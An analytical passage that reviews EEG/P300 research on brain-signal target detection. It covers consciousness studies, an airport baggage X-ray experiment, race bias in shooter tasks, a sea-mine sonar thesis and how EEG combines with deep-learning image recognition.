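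If the workspace can hold only one item at a time, a second target that arrives too soon after the first should still evoke early activity in the visual areas but not late activity. Claire Sergent, Dehaene and a colleague also linked the P3b to awareness in a 2005 attentional-blink experiment. In *The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence*, Ye, Lyu and colleagues (2019) tried to rule out guesswork by having participants look for barely visible stimuli and rate their confidence in each answer. After the researchers removed the answers given with no confidence, the P3 was still larger when people reported seeing the stimulus.

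If the workspace theorists were right that the P3b marks the moment the analyst becomes aware of the target, Kruse's order of events would be wrong for this wave. But the participants in these experiments had to report what they saw, so anyone who saw a digit also had to hold it in memory, judge it and choose an answer. The P3b could come from any of those steps.

### Seeing a picture without having to report it

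*Distinguishing the neural correlates of perceptual awareness and post-perceptual processing* (Cohen, Ortego and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to separate awareness from reporting. The researchers showed people images of animals and objects, some visible and some hidden by masks. Participants reported what they saw on half of the trials and viewed the same kinds of images without reporting them on the other half.

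People produced a robust P3b when they had to report what they saw and none when they did not. Someone who saw a dog was aware of it whether or not they had to report it, so if awareness were enough to produce a P3b, the wave should have appeared in both cases. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the P3b is tied to what the viewer does with the picture after perceiving it.

Their result shows that people can be aware of a picture without having a P3b. It does not support the developers' claim of detection without awareness, which would require a P3b to an image that nobody could see. The experiment produced no such P3b.

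Participants in "no-report" experiments still have a task. In a related brain-imaging experiment, Hatamimajoumerd et al. (2022) had participants count green disks that appeared among pictures of animals and objects. Participants looked at the same place and stayed alert, but the animals and objects were irrelevant to their task. A P3b also doesn't require speech or movement, since silently counting targets in an oddball task produces one. An operator silently watching an image stream for trucks therefore resembles the participants who had to report much more than those who counted disks.

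Earlier experiments by Michael Pitts, a co-author of the 2020 study, had separated awareness of shapes from their relevance to the task in three phases. People first worked on a distracting task and failed to notice the shapes. They then learned about the shapes and could see them, but continued the same task. Finally, they had to respond to the shapes. An early negative wave appeared once people were aware of the shapes, but the P3b appeared only when the shapes became part of the task. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, a 2014 paper from this line of work, distinguishes being conscious of something from retrieving it for a report. Schlossmacher et al. (2020) extended the approach to unexpected changes in a series and found that late brain responses depended on attention to the task, not on awareness.

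### Did the silent viewers see as well?

One objection to all of these experiments is that people may see something less well when it doesn't matter to them. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* criticises the early three-phase studies for waiting until the end of a 600-trial block to ask people what they had noticed. By then they had to generalise from memories that were, on average, more than five minutes old. If they had noticed a shape on only some trials, the average EEG would mix trials with and without awareness.

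Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested the objection with a design modelled on the 2020 experiment. Forty-eight people saw faint striped patches while counting green rings. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to adjust a patch until it looked like the ones they had just seen. The original patches had an opacity of 0.6, on a scale from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque), but people set theirs to 0.326 on average. After a second round, in which they had to report the direction of the stripes on each trial, they chose 0.566. A second group, who reported the stripes in both rounds, chose similar values each time, so practice did not explain the increase.

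The objection was therefore fair, although people adjusted the patches from memory and may have remembered them as fainter than they had looked. Chen and colleagues then recorded EEG to check whether faintness could remove the P3b. When they lowered the real contrast from 0.6 to 0.3, people continued to report the stripes and the P3b hardly changed.

This makes it unlikely that the wave disappeared because the pictures looked faint. It doesn't fully remove the concern about attention, because trying to identify a faint patch differs from ignoring a strong one, and people still identified about 96 per cent of the faint patches correctly. But if withdrawing attention abolishes the P3b and people can still see the picture, the wave isn't a measure of seeing.

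*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* describes a more recent design that also deals with the problem of memory. Pictures appeared while people played a video game, and on some trials a question about what they had seen followed about half a second later. On those trials, the P3b came 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture, which was 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question. Without a question there was no P3b, even on trials that a classifier had labelled as seen. The P3b evidently depended on the question, and it came long after the earlier signs of awareness.

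### Five delays and four waves

Cohen and Pitts returned to masking with a finer test in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (Cohen, Dembski and colleagues, 2024). A face appeared for 8 milliseconds, and a mask followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face's onset. The researchers set the contrast of the faces for each person so that about half would be visible at the middle delay. In one part of the experiment, people reported whether they had seen a face. In the other, they pressed a button only for a green ring, which was equally likely to appear with or without a face.

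When asked, people reported seeing 1 per cent of the faces at the shortest delay, then 4, 58, 89 and 95 per cent as the delay grew. A wave linked to awareness should therefore change little between the two shortest delays, rise sharply over the middle ones, and level off between the two longest. It should follow the same pattern when people are not asked about the faces. The researchers chose the time windows for three of the waves using data from 15 people, then tested them on 25 others. They added the N170/VAN window afterwards.

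| Wave | Milliseconds after the face | When people reported faces | When people looked for rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100–140 | Grew from the shortest delay | Same pattern |
| N170/VAN | 140–200 | Grew from the shortest delay | Grew from the shortest delay, levelled off at the middle one |
| N2 | 250–290 | No match with the share of faces seen | Matched the share of faces seen |
| P3b | 300–500 | Rose sharply as faces became visible | Not detected |

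In the reporting part, the P3b did not differ significantly between the two shortest delays, at which people saw almost no faces. Cohen and colleagues give a *t* value of 1.76 and a *p* value of 0.86, which cannot both be right, because that *t* value with 25 people corresponds to a *p* of about 0.09. Neither *p* value is evidence that invisible faces produce a P3b.

The N2, a negative wave over the front and middle of the head, met all the conditions for a sign of awareness that does not depend on reporting. If it is one, awareness usually comes before the P3b. The researchers could not confirm that people saw the faces equally well when looking for rings, because asking would have made them report the faces, as in the other part of the experiment. The N2 was obscured when people did report faces, and the researchers suggested that the larger P3b had overlapped with it. The N2 was somewhat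 clearer in the 20 people with the smallest P3b, which fits this explanation, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results.

The order is less clear in the video-game experiment, where a frontal wave that may reflect a second stage of awareness lasted from about 320 to 550 milliseconds. A P3b that starts at 300 milliseconds could overlap with this wave, so it might start slightly before awareness is complete. That is about the most support these experiments give to the idea that the P300 comes first, and it doesn't come close to showing a discovery "long before" awareness.

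### How a cautious viewer can seem to detect unconsciously

Cohen and colleagues compared trials grouped by the mask's delay, which the experimenter controls. Ye and colleagues grouped trials by the viewer's answer, as the San Diego team did with its missed airplanes. Grouping by answer is risky because the answer also depends on how strict the viewer's criterion is.

Suppose pictures without a target produce an internal signal that averages 0, and pictures with a target produce one that averages *d*. Both vary from trial to trial in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer says "seen" when the signal exceeds her criterion *c*. The average signal for the targets she calls unseen is then

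$$d-\frac{\varphi(c-d)}{\Phi(c-d)}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. Take *d* as 1.5 for two viewers who see equally well. A lenient viewer with a criterion of 0.5 misses 16 per cent of the targets, and their signals average about 0, the same as pictures with no target. A strict viewer with a criterion of 2 misses 69 per cent, and the signals for those average about 1. A classifier reading this signal would find targets that the strict viewer "did not see" and conclude that her brain had detected them unconsciously. In fact she only demanded more before saying yes.

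Researchers can produce this effect deliberately. When they fine people for false alarms instead of misses, people become stricter about reporting targets. The EEG for reported or unreported targets can then become easier to classify, even though people's ability to tell targets from non-targets has barely changed. Asking people to rate how clearly they saw the target doesn't solve the problem, because the ratings shift too. Researchers therefore need to measure the viewer's criterion before they can use unreported targets to draw conclusions about unconscious detection.

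Comparing trials by delay avoids the sorting problem, but a viewer who calls a face unseen at 33 milliseconds may still have glimpsed it faintly and been too unsure to report it. Cohen and colleagues told participants to expect a detection rate of about 50 per cent, partly to keep them from loosening their criterion in frustration and reporting faces that were not there.

### What Dehaene conceded

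By 2026 Dehaene had accepted much of the criticism. In his lecture he agreed that reporting adds brain activity that conscious experience does not strictly require, and that the P3b "is not a universal signature of conscious ignition". He now treats it as a good marker of conscious processing, meaning that the person is doing something with what she perceives. The P3b can disappear when a picture is familiar, repeated or irrelevant to the task, even though she is aware of the picture.

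He kept the workspace theory. The N2 in the 2024 experiment rose abruptly as faces became visible, so he could still point to ignition without a report, though earlier than the P3b. He also presented a new analysis by Hutchinson, Dehaene, Slagter and Pitts, submitted for publication in 2026. It uses a classifier to measure how long a pattern of brain activity lasts. The classifier learns a rule for distinguishing two kinds of trial using the EEG at one moment, then applies that rule at other moments. If a rule learned at 300 milliseconds still works at 350, the pattern has lasted at least 50 milliseconds.

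In data from three earlier experiments, they found a series of briefly stable patterns from about 200 milliseconds onwards whenever people were aware of the picture, with or without a P3b. Agreement between Pitts and Dehaene makes this finding somewhat more credible, because Pitts's experiments had done the most to discredit the P3b as a signature of awareness. But the 2024 experiment found a stable late pattern only when people reported the faces. The two results may be compatible, because the new patterns are shorter-lived, but the new analysis needs independent confirmation before anyone treats these patterns as a marker of awareness.

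Dehaene and his critics agree that a person can be aware of something without a P3b. They now disagree mainly about which brain activity accompanies awareness. When a target matters to the viewer's task, the P3b most likely comes as she becomes aware of the target or shortly afterwards. Neither side's evidence supports the developers' view that the P300 regularly comes well before awareness.

### The signals at 150 milliseconds

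Kruse's claim is more plausible for brain activity that comes before the P300. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each one contained an animal. The EEG for photographs with animals began to differ from that for the others about 150 milliseconds after the flash, roughly half the time a P300 takes to start. Honeywell's boat study found differences at about the same time. Kruse's figure of 200 milliseconds for EEG detection suggests that she may have meant these earlier signals.

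The 2024 masking experiment is some evidence that early activity does not require awareness. Lengthening the delay from 17 to 33 milliseconds barely increased the number of visible faces, but the waves at 100 to 140 and 140 to 200 milliseconds both grew. The visual system evidently responded more strongly to faces that people almost never reported seeing.

The wave at 100 to 140 milliseconds, however, followed the same pattern whether people were looking for faces or for green rings, so a system could not use it to determine which of the two the operator was looking for. The signal in Thorpe's experiment is a better candidate for a target signal because his participants were searching for animals. But photographs of animals also differ from other photographs in their shapes and textures, which could account for part of an early difference. The P3b is more useful to engineers because it depends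 on the viewer's task, and that dependence takes time to develop.

Existing systems don't rely on the early signals alone. The EEG of Columbia's example viewer still gave useful information as late as 800 to 900 milliseconds, when she had probably been aware of the target for some time. One could more fairly say that a system acts ahead of awareness if it used only activity before 200 milliseconds, but that system would discard the P300.

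### An operator who is searching on instruction

Workspace theory uses "preconscious" more narrowly than the developers do. Kyroudis explains that it describes information strong enough to become conscious but kept from doing so because the person's attention is elsewhere. The term poorly fits an operator whose whole job is to attend to the image stream. It could apply to a second truck that appears during an attentional blink, while she is still occupied with the first. But the P300 shrinks when people miss such targets, which makes the signal weakest in the cases that best fit the term.

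The speed of the display doesn't make the operator's viewing unconscious either. Dehaene cites recordings from neurons in the frontal cortex of monkeys that revealed which picture the animal had just been shown, even when pictures appeared at ten a second and the animal had no task. On his theory, the monkeys may have been briefly conscious of each picture. They can't report what they saw, though, and other theories would interpret the recordings differently. An operator may likewise be briefly aware of many images that she could not describe a minute later.

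A positive score doesn't prove that she was aware of the target either. A classifier combines activity from several moments, including early ones, and sometimes classifies noise as a response. Even a clear P3b shows only that she was probably processing the picture for her task.

That task begins with a conscious instruction. Vogelstein wrote that the P300 distinguishes targets when the user "is instructed or chooses" to look for them. If a user is ordered to find trucks, her brain responds automatically to each one, although she may be fully aware of the truck.

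For such an operator, "preconscious" can reasonably mean that the brain response begins before she moves or has had time to consider what should happen next. If the truck is an ambulance, she may consciously see a truck and produce a P300 a moment before she notices the red cross on its side.

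## The airport baggage experiment: which threats the brain response misses

Trucks look much alike, so an operator told to find them can usually recognize one, but many threats vary in appearance. Airport security officers look for weapons that come in many shapes and that passengers sometimes hide, which makes baggage a harder test for EEG than helipads or airplanes. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues recorded the EEG of 12 working officers as they viewed X-rays of luggage at ten a second. The officers' EEG reliably showed a P300 for types of weapon with a typical appearance, but not for more variable types.

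### Fifty X-rays in five seconds

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, supplied false-colour X-rays of real bags, each scanned from above and from the side. The researchers cut the X-rays into chips and showed them in bursts of 50. In each burst, 49 chips came from harmless bags. The other chip showed a weapon in 60 of the 100 bursts. In the remaining 40, it showed the part of a bag where a weapon had been before someone removed it. This is a good control because the clutter around the weapon stays the same.

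After each burst, the officers pressed a button to report whether they had seen a threat. The researchers told them to apply their usual procedures but did not tell them which items to expect. Half of the weapons were the typical type and half were the variable type, which the researchers describe as generally harder to detect. They mention guns and improvised bombs but do not say which belonged to which type.

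The researchers recorded EEG from 128 electrodes and averaged the responses to each kind of chip, leaving out one officer who had blinked too often. Typical weapons produced positive peaks at the front of the head at about 400 milliseconds and over the centre at about 700. The response to variable weapons did not differ from the response to the same bags without a weapon.

The officers' answers followed a similar pattern. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

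| Weapon and view | "Threat" when the weapon was there | "Threat" when it was not | Weapons actually noticed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, from above | 98% | 25% | 97% |
| Typical, from the side | 65% | 28% | 51% |
| Variable, from above | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| Variable, from the side | 32% | 28% | 6% |

### Did the signal fail, or did the officers?

The officers reported threats in about a quarter of the bursts that contained none, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky. Suppose an officer either notices the weapon or answers as she would if it were absent. If y is the share of "threat" answers with a weapon present and g the share without one, the share of weapons she really noticed is

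$$\frac{y-g}{1-g}$$

For variable weapons seen from above, this gives (0.39 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 19 per cent. The model is crude, but it implies that each officer noticed only three or four of the 30 variable weapons, if the bursts were split evenly between the two views.

So few detections would barely change an average over 30 bursts. If each one produced a wave of 5 microvolts (an invented figure) and the missed weapons produced none, the average would be about 0.6 microvolts. Averaging only the bursts with correct answers would not solve this, because by the same estimate about half of those answers were lucky guesses for weapons seen from above, and five in six for weapons seen from the side. Trumbo and colleagues recognised that an officer may have given the right answer because of some other chip in the burst, in which case any P300 would have followed that chip.

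The experiment therefore can't establish that a variable weapon evokes no P300 in someone who recognises it. More likely, the officers rarely recognised one in a tenth of a second. Either way, a scanner that relied on the P300 would miss these weapons.

This result is also some evidence against unconscious detection. The officers each failed to report about 19 of the 30 variable weapons. If their brains had regularly registered those weapons without their knowledge, as DARPA's claim implies, the average brain response should have differed from the average for bags with no weapon. Eleven people are too few to rule out a small difference, but the result does not support the claim.

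The experiment's conditions were fairly favorable to the method. The TSA had rated every bag as easy, and each weapon fitted inside one chip, whereas an automatic program would split some weapons across chips. Trumbo and colleagues also did not build a classifier, so a reliable P300 here means a clear average over many bursts. How often a program could detect a typical weapon from a single response is unknown.

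### The same picture under a different instruction

Both types of weapon were equally rare, at one chip in 50, and the officers had the same instruction throughout. The difference between the two types therefore most likely came from how easily the officers could recognise them. Emotion can also affect the P300, along with rarity, attention and the viewer's instructions. Manfredi, Comfort and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* that the wave is sensitive to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. A picture of a wounded child may therefore produce a large response even if it has nothing to do with the search.

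The same X-ray of a laptop should produce a large P300 in an officer looking for laptops but little response in one looking for knives. But opposite instructions can produce the same signal. A picture of a man with a rifle over his shoulder and his hands in the air should produce a P300 both in an operator searching for armed men and in one searching for men who are surrendering. A program trained to detect the P300 would receive much the same signal from both operators, although the first would count towards an attack and the second would be a reason not to attack. The signal is evidence that the picture matches what the operator is searching for, but not that an armed man is still fighting, which an attacker has a legal duty to establish, or that a truck has no civilians in the back.

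The baggage experiment suggests that showing the pictures twice, first to search for armed men and then for signs of surrender, could work badly. A rifle has a typical shape, but a man may surrender by raising his hands, waving a shirt, dropping his weapon or lying still, and from a distance some of these look like ordinary movement. Signs of surrender vary, like the variable weapons in the experiment, so the second search would probably miss more than the first. The system would then be better at finding grounds for an attack than reasons to hold back. If a canvas cover hides the passengers in the truck, no instruction will help.

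### Early responses and race

Classifiers usually also use brain activity from before the P300, some of which varies with the race of the person in the picture. A system could in principle act on a stereotype that the operator would have corrected a moment later.

Most of the evidence comes from a video game in which a man suddenly appears in a street or park, holding either a gun or something harmless such as a phone. The player has less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half the men are Black and half are White. Yara Mekawi and a colleague combined 42 studies of such decisions. In NPR's *Are most people more likely to pull the trigger of a gun* (2015), Mekawi said that people were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and more ready to shoot Black men in general.

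Correll, Urland and Ito (2006), in *Event-related potentials and the decision to shoot*, recorded EEG during the game. According to the laboratory's account, University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma*, players' brain responses to Black men and White men differed about 230 milliseconds after the men appeared. Players with a larger difference showed more bias. The response was partly in the P2, a positive wave around 200 milliseconds that researchers associate with attention, and partly in the N2 that follows it. Rivera-Rodriguez, Sherwood and colleagues (2021), in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, report that the P2 in that experiment was larger for men with guns than for men with harmless objects, and larger for Black men than for White men.

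Because of this overlap, a classifier trained to separate armed from unarmed men might learn to treat a large P2 as evidence that a man is armed, and it would then give unarmed Black men higher scores too. The effect on a single noisy response would probably be small. If it raised the scores of unarmed Black men by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of unarmed White men would flag just over 6 per cent of unarmed Black men, or about a fifth more. The shooter experiments did not train target classifiers, so this is an inference.

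The 2006 experiment also showed the man and the object together, so the response to his race can't be separated from the response to the pairing. Rivera-Rodriguez and colleagues showed students a face, then an object 220 milliseconds later, and asked whether the object was a weapon. They also made some of the students angry. Among the 41 calm students with usable EEG, Black faces evoked a larger P2 than White faces, by 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations depending on the part of the scalp, and a smaller N2, by 0.30 to 0.43 standard deviations. The angry students showed no such P2 difference.

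Yet the race of the face had no detectable effect on errors or speed in the 103 students whose answers the team analysed. An early brain response to race can evidently occur without a biased decision. The students mistook harmless objects for weapons much more often than the reverse, averaging 23.6 errors against 13.9, regardless of the face's race. This tendency may be a more serious problem than racial bias for an operator trying to tell a rake from a rifle.

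*Within-person dynamics of attention to race and expression of race bias* (Brancaleone, Cofresí and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether people correct an early response. It analysed data from 123 White students who did a similar task. Their P2 averaged 2.12 microvolts for Black faces and 0.54 for White faces. The study also compared each student's trials with one another. When a Black face evoked an unusually large P2, students with little personal motivation to avoid prejudice tended to show more bias, while highly motivated students tended to show less.

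If this result holds up, a large P2 indicates attention to race, and what a person does with that attention varies. The correction would appear in the button press, by which time a classifier might already have used the P2. However, the researchers did not preregister their analysis, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The students also had only 500 milliseconds to answer, so whatever reduced their bias was quick self-control rather than ordinary reflection.

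Evidence that a little more time helps is mixed. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that a deadline of 630 milliseconds commonly produces biased errors, while a deadline of 850 mostly produces biased response times. *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, which used Arab and White targets, found no bias among 330 people at 630 milliseconds but clear bias among 290 people at 850. The researchers had registered these studies in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, police and civilians responded faster to armed Arab targets than to armed White ones (by 0.34 standard deviations) and made fewer errors (by 0.23). Both differences are modest. *Pulling away from the trigger* also found a racial difference for armed men, but none for unarmed men.

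There is better reason to think that effort matters. Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, argue that practice makes players more accurate and less biased partly because they learn to think hard about the task, and that the benefit shrinks when they have something else to think about. An operator watching ten pictures a second while listening to a radio has little attention left for that kind of thinking.

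What people have recently read can also affect whether they shoot. Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of stereotypes on decisions to shoot*, gave 70 students a newspaper story about armed robbers before the game. Students who read about Black robbers needed less evidence to shoot Black men than White men. Students who read about White robbers became readier to shoot White men, so the evidence they needed did not differ significantly between the two groups. The stories did not significantly change how well students could tell guns from other objects. A military briefing might shift an operator's threshold in the same way, and a classifier's score would not show the shift.

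These are all laboratory tasks, mostly with students, and participants press a button rather than fire a gun. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, argue that such tasks offer limited insight into what police officers do in the field. This limitation matters less for neural target detection, where people also make very fast judgments about pictures on a screen. The evidence gives developers good reason to compare false-alarm rates for different groups of people before they use such a system, but it doesn't establish that the rates would differ.

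### Adding bags to the search or clearing them

In fairness to EEG, if the variable weapons are generally harder to detect, as the researchers write, officers probably miss more of them in ordinary screening too. But the experiment did not include an ordinary search for comparison. At ten chips a second, the officers had no time to move their eyes around an X-ray, and they would probably have done better with several seconds per bag.

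Trumbo and colleagues suggest using the method as a second check. Normally, a bag that the first screener does not flag gets no further look, so a fast EEG pass could find some of the weapons she missed. In an invented example, she misses 5 in 100 typical weapons and 40 in 100 variable ones. If the second pass caught 97 per cent of the missed typical weapons and 19 per cent of the missed variable ones, as estimated for bags seen from above, the number still missed would fall from 5 to almost none for typical weapons and from 40 to about 32 for variable ones. The second check would therefore help least with variable weapons, which the screener misses more often. It would catch fewer weapons than this if those the screener missed are also harder than usual to spot on the second pass.

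Still, EEG used as a second check can only add bags to the list for inspection. A weapon it misses is no more likely to get through than it was without the EEG, and a false alarm takes an officer a few minutes to clear. If the airport instead used EEG as a first filter and waved through every bag that didn't produce a P300, most of the variable weapons would get through.

The same distinction applies to a military search. If the P300 is used only to select pictures for review, it need not reflect any legal judgment, because an analyst can look at the man with the rifle and see that his hands are up. She needs the full picture, enough time to study it and the authority to reject it. She also needs a reason to look for signs of surrender, because the system flagged the picture as probably showing an armed man.

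## The sea-mine experiment and deep learning: what the brain signal still adds

In the airport experiment a person saw every picture. In several of the military designs, software chooses the pictures and the viewer's EEG only re-scores them, so the value of the EEG depends on how good the software already is. Barngrover's doctoral thesis, *Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (2014), compared EEG and software on the same images in a sea-mine experiment. Brain responses did better than a simple detector with some viewers and worse with others. Image-recognition software has improved a lot since then, and newer experiments suggest that the EEG now helps mainly with the pictures that are hardest for software.

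### Mines on the floor of San Diego Bay

Side-scan sonar builds a picture of the seabed from echoes. A mine usually appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it. Barngrover used 450 sonar pictures from Navy test fields in San Diego Bay. They contain 150 views of 17 inert mines, which the underwater vehicle passed over many times. UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface* mistakenly describes these views as 150 mines. Barngrover calls the pictures relatively easy, although some show rocks, ripples in the sand or distortion from the vehicle's turns.

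The detector used Haar-like features, which compare the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It slid a small window across each picture and rejected windows without the right pattern of light and dark. It was trained on 975 other sonar pictures. Barngrover made it stricter by requiring more of the neighbouring windows to look like a mine as well.

The viewers wore a wireless headset with nine electrodes and watched patches of seabed at five per second. Columbia's method turned their EEG into a score for each patch. Six people first tried this without the detector, on patches each covering about a sixteenth of a sonar image. They did poorly, probably because a fifth of a second is too short to search such a large patch for a small mine.

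In the main experiment, the detector cut out a small patch around each candidate and the EEG scores decided which candidates to keep. Barngrover tested three settings of the detector:

| Neighbouring windows required | Mines found by software alone | False positives per km², software alone | Viewers | Result with EEG added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 146.21 | 13 | Less accurate overall than the software with every viewer |
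| 2 | 96% | 28.24 | 6 | Better with one viewer; a couple of others better at some false-positive rates |
| 4 | 90% | 11.00 | 5 | Much better with two viewers; a couple of others slightly better over part of the range |

Barngrover plotted the combined results as curves and gave few exact figures. At the loosest setting, one viewer's EEG removed about 50 of the 146 false positives per square kilometre while keeping a high hit rate. At the strictest setting, the average viewer did about as well as the software alone. Even a perfect viewer could have found only about 90 per cent of the mines at that setting, because the software had already discarded the rest.

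The false-positive densities look far too low. At the strictest setting the software made 287 false detections, which at 11 per square kilometre implies a search area of 26 square kilometres. Each picture would then cover a strip 60 metres wide and almost a kilometre long, and the detector's window would span about 28 metres of seabed, much longer than a mine. If each picture covers a roughly square area, the true densities are about sixteen times higher. Such an error would affect the software and the combined system equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

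Barngrover also had to add 2,985 patches of empty seabed to the 415 candidates from the strictest setting to keep mines at about 4 per cent of the stream. Showing all 3,400 images at five a second takes over 11 minutes, while a person could look at each of the 415 candidates for a second in about seven. The journal version, Barngrover et al.'s *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, acknowledges that a real mission would not guarantee the 4 per cent. An operator would have to estimate how common mines were to know how many empty patches to add.

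Another version combined the image features with the EEG scores of five or six viewers in a new classifier, which outperformed both the original detector and the best single viewer. Some of that gain may have come from the new training, because Barngrover trained the classifier on half of the San Diego pictures and tested it on the other half, which probably showed many of the same 17 mines. Training a classifier on the same pictures with only the image features would have shown how much the EEG contributed, but the thesis does not include this comparison.

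Better software could also improve detection considerably without EEG. Elsewhere in the thesis, adding two more kinds of image feature raised the share of mines found from about 76 to 89 per cent, at roughly three false positives per square kilometre.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining two pieces of evidence. The odds of a mine are the probability that a patch contains one divided by the probability that it does not. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result points to a mine: it is the chance of that result when a mine is present, divided by the chance of the same result when there is none. If the errors of the machine and the brain signal are independent, then

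$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_{\text{machine}} \times LR_{\text{brain}}$$

The machine's and the EEG's results are independent only if knowing the machine's result doesn't help predict the EEG's, both among patches that contain mines and among empty patches.

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose an EEG classifier flags 80 per cent of mines and 20 per cent of empty patches. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it quadruples the odds that a patch contains a mine. Suppose also that 100 of 100,000 patches contain mines, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A weak detector that finds 80 per cent of the mines and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the empty patches has a likelihood ratio of 8. A strong one that finds 95 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent has a ratio of 950.

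| | Mines flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detector alone | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Weak detector and EEG both flag | 64 | 1,998 | 3.1% |
| Strong detector alone | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Strong detector and EEG both flag | 76 | 20 | 79% |

The EEG quadruples the odds in both cases, but it removes about 500 false alarms for every mine it loses with the weak detector and only about four with the strong one. A navy would be very unlikely to accept missing 19 mines to avoid checking 80 patches, which a person could do in a few minutes. For comparison, DARPA reported that its threat warning system cut false alarms from 810 to five. If the EEG alone accounted for that reduction, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 150.

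Shared errors reduce the benefit further. A rock with a mine-like shadow can mislead both the software and the viewer. If the EEG classifier flags half of the strong detector's false alarms instead of a fifth, its likelihood ratio among the detector's candidates falls to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The share of mines among the objects that both flag then falls from 79 to 60 per cent.

Designers can avoid losing so many mines by combining graded scores instead of requiring two flags. Assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and let d be the distance between the average scores for mines and non-mines, in standard deviations. For the best weighted combination of the two scores,

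$$d^2 = \frac{d_m^2 + d_b^2 - 2r\,d_m d_b}{1-r^2}$$

where the subscripts stand for machine and brain, and r is the correlation between their errors. Give the brain signal a d of 1.2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.80. With independent errors, it raises a weak detector (d = 1) from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.87, and a strong one (d = 3) from 0.983 to 0.989. With a correlation of 0.4, the weak combination reaches only 0.83 and the strong detector gains nothing at all. The EEG is still much better than guessing in that last case, but it contains no useful information that the machine lacks.

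Some kinds of deception would fool both the software and a human viewer, while others would fool only one of them. A convincing inflatable launcher should evoke a P300 in someone looking for launchers, so the EEG would reinforce the software's mistake. A painted pattern that confuses a neural network may have little effect on a person, so a human viewer's second opinion would be more useful in that case.

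### The premise that people see better

The early programs assumed that human vision was better than software. Vogelstein wrote in 2013 that a toddler could often pick out and label the objects in a picture more effectively than a supercomputer. His laboratory had software modelled on the visual system that could recognise an object after training on tens or hundreds of examples, but none of it matched people on complex images. A year later, Barngrover still described human object recognition as "unmatched".

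Deep learning has removed much of the basis for that assumption. An engineer had specified the rectangles that Barngrover's detector could compare, whereas a deep neural network learns its own features from labelled pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) now uses computer vision like Maven's. This is evidence that the agency finds it useful, but it does not show how accurate the technology is on rare targets or unfamiliar terrain.

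Researchers who still work on EEG target detection make a narrower case for it. In *Adaptive Modality Balanced Online Knowledge Distillation for Brain-Eye-Computer based Dim Object Detection* (2024), Li, Yan and colleagues accept that deep learning has transformed computer vision but argue that it remains unreliable for small objects in aerial pictures, especially against cluttered backgrounds, from changing angles and with few training examples. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024), a project on finding people from the air in search and rescue, lists low resolution and partly hidden objects among the subjects of current research. Military targets often combine these problems, because crews hide their vehicles and a new type of launcher may appear in only a few photographs.

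### A neural network and EEG on the same pictures

People should have an advantage over neural networks in spotting camouflaged objects. In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested neural networks, EEG and a combination of the two on 2,500 pictures. Half contained a camouflaged object and half showed only similar background. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of empty pictures correctly called empty, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

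| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two programs designed to outline camouflaged objects | 72.4% and 78.8% |
| EEG alone, average of eight people | 76.8% |
| General image network | 88.0% |
| Same network with improved training | 89.9% |
| Improved network plus EEG, average | 92.6% |
| Improved network plus EEG, best person | 95.6% |

The network was therefore much more accurate than the average person's EEG, even on pictures chosen to be hard. Yang and colleagues report that their full method gained 4.56 percentage points over the ordinary network, but 1.92 of those points came from better training and 2.64 from the EEG.

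To decide which pictures a person should see, the program gave the network several altered copies of each one, for example with the colours changed or part of it covered. If the network's answers varied, the program treated the picture as uncertain. For the least certain pictures, it then replaced the network's answer with the one from the EEG. Replacing 20 per cent of the answers worked best. When the program replaced 40 per cent, the combination did worse than the network alone for three of the eight people.

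This selection explains how a weaker signal can improve a stronger one. In a separate set of pictures used to monitor training, the network's balanced accuracy on its least certain fifth was only 53 per cent by the end. If the EEG had been as accurate on such pictures as it was on average, replacing those answers should have added about

$$0.2 \times (76.8 - 53.3) = 4.7$$

percentage points. The actual gain at that setting was 2.9 points, which implies that the EEG was right on only about 68 per cent of the hard pictures. The estimate is rough because the two accuracy figures come from different pictures, but the shortfall is what one would expect if the same pictures are difficult for both.

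Yang and colleagues noticed that people also found it hard to see the objects the network missed, but could easily tell when it had reported an object in an empty picture. A human viewer is therefore more useful for clearing the network's false alarms than for recovering its misses. Camouflage also makes the P300 smaller and later, so the EEG signal is weaker for the kind of objects the network tends to miss.

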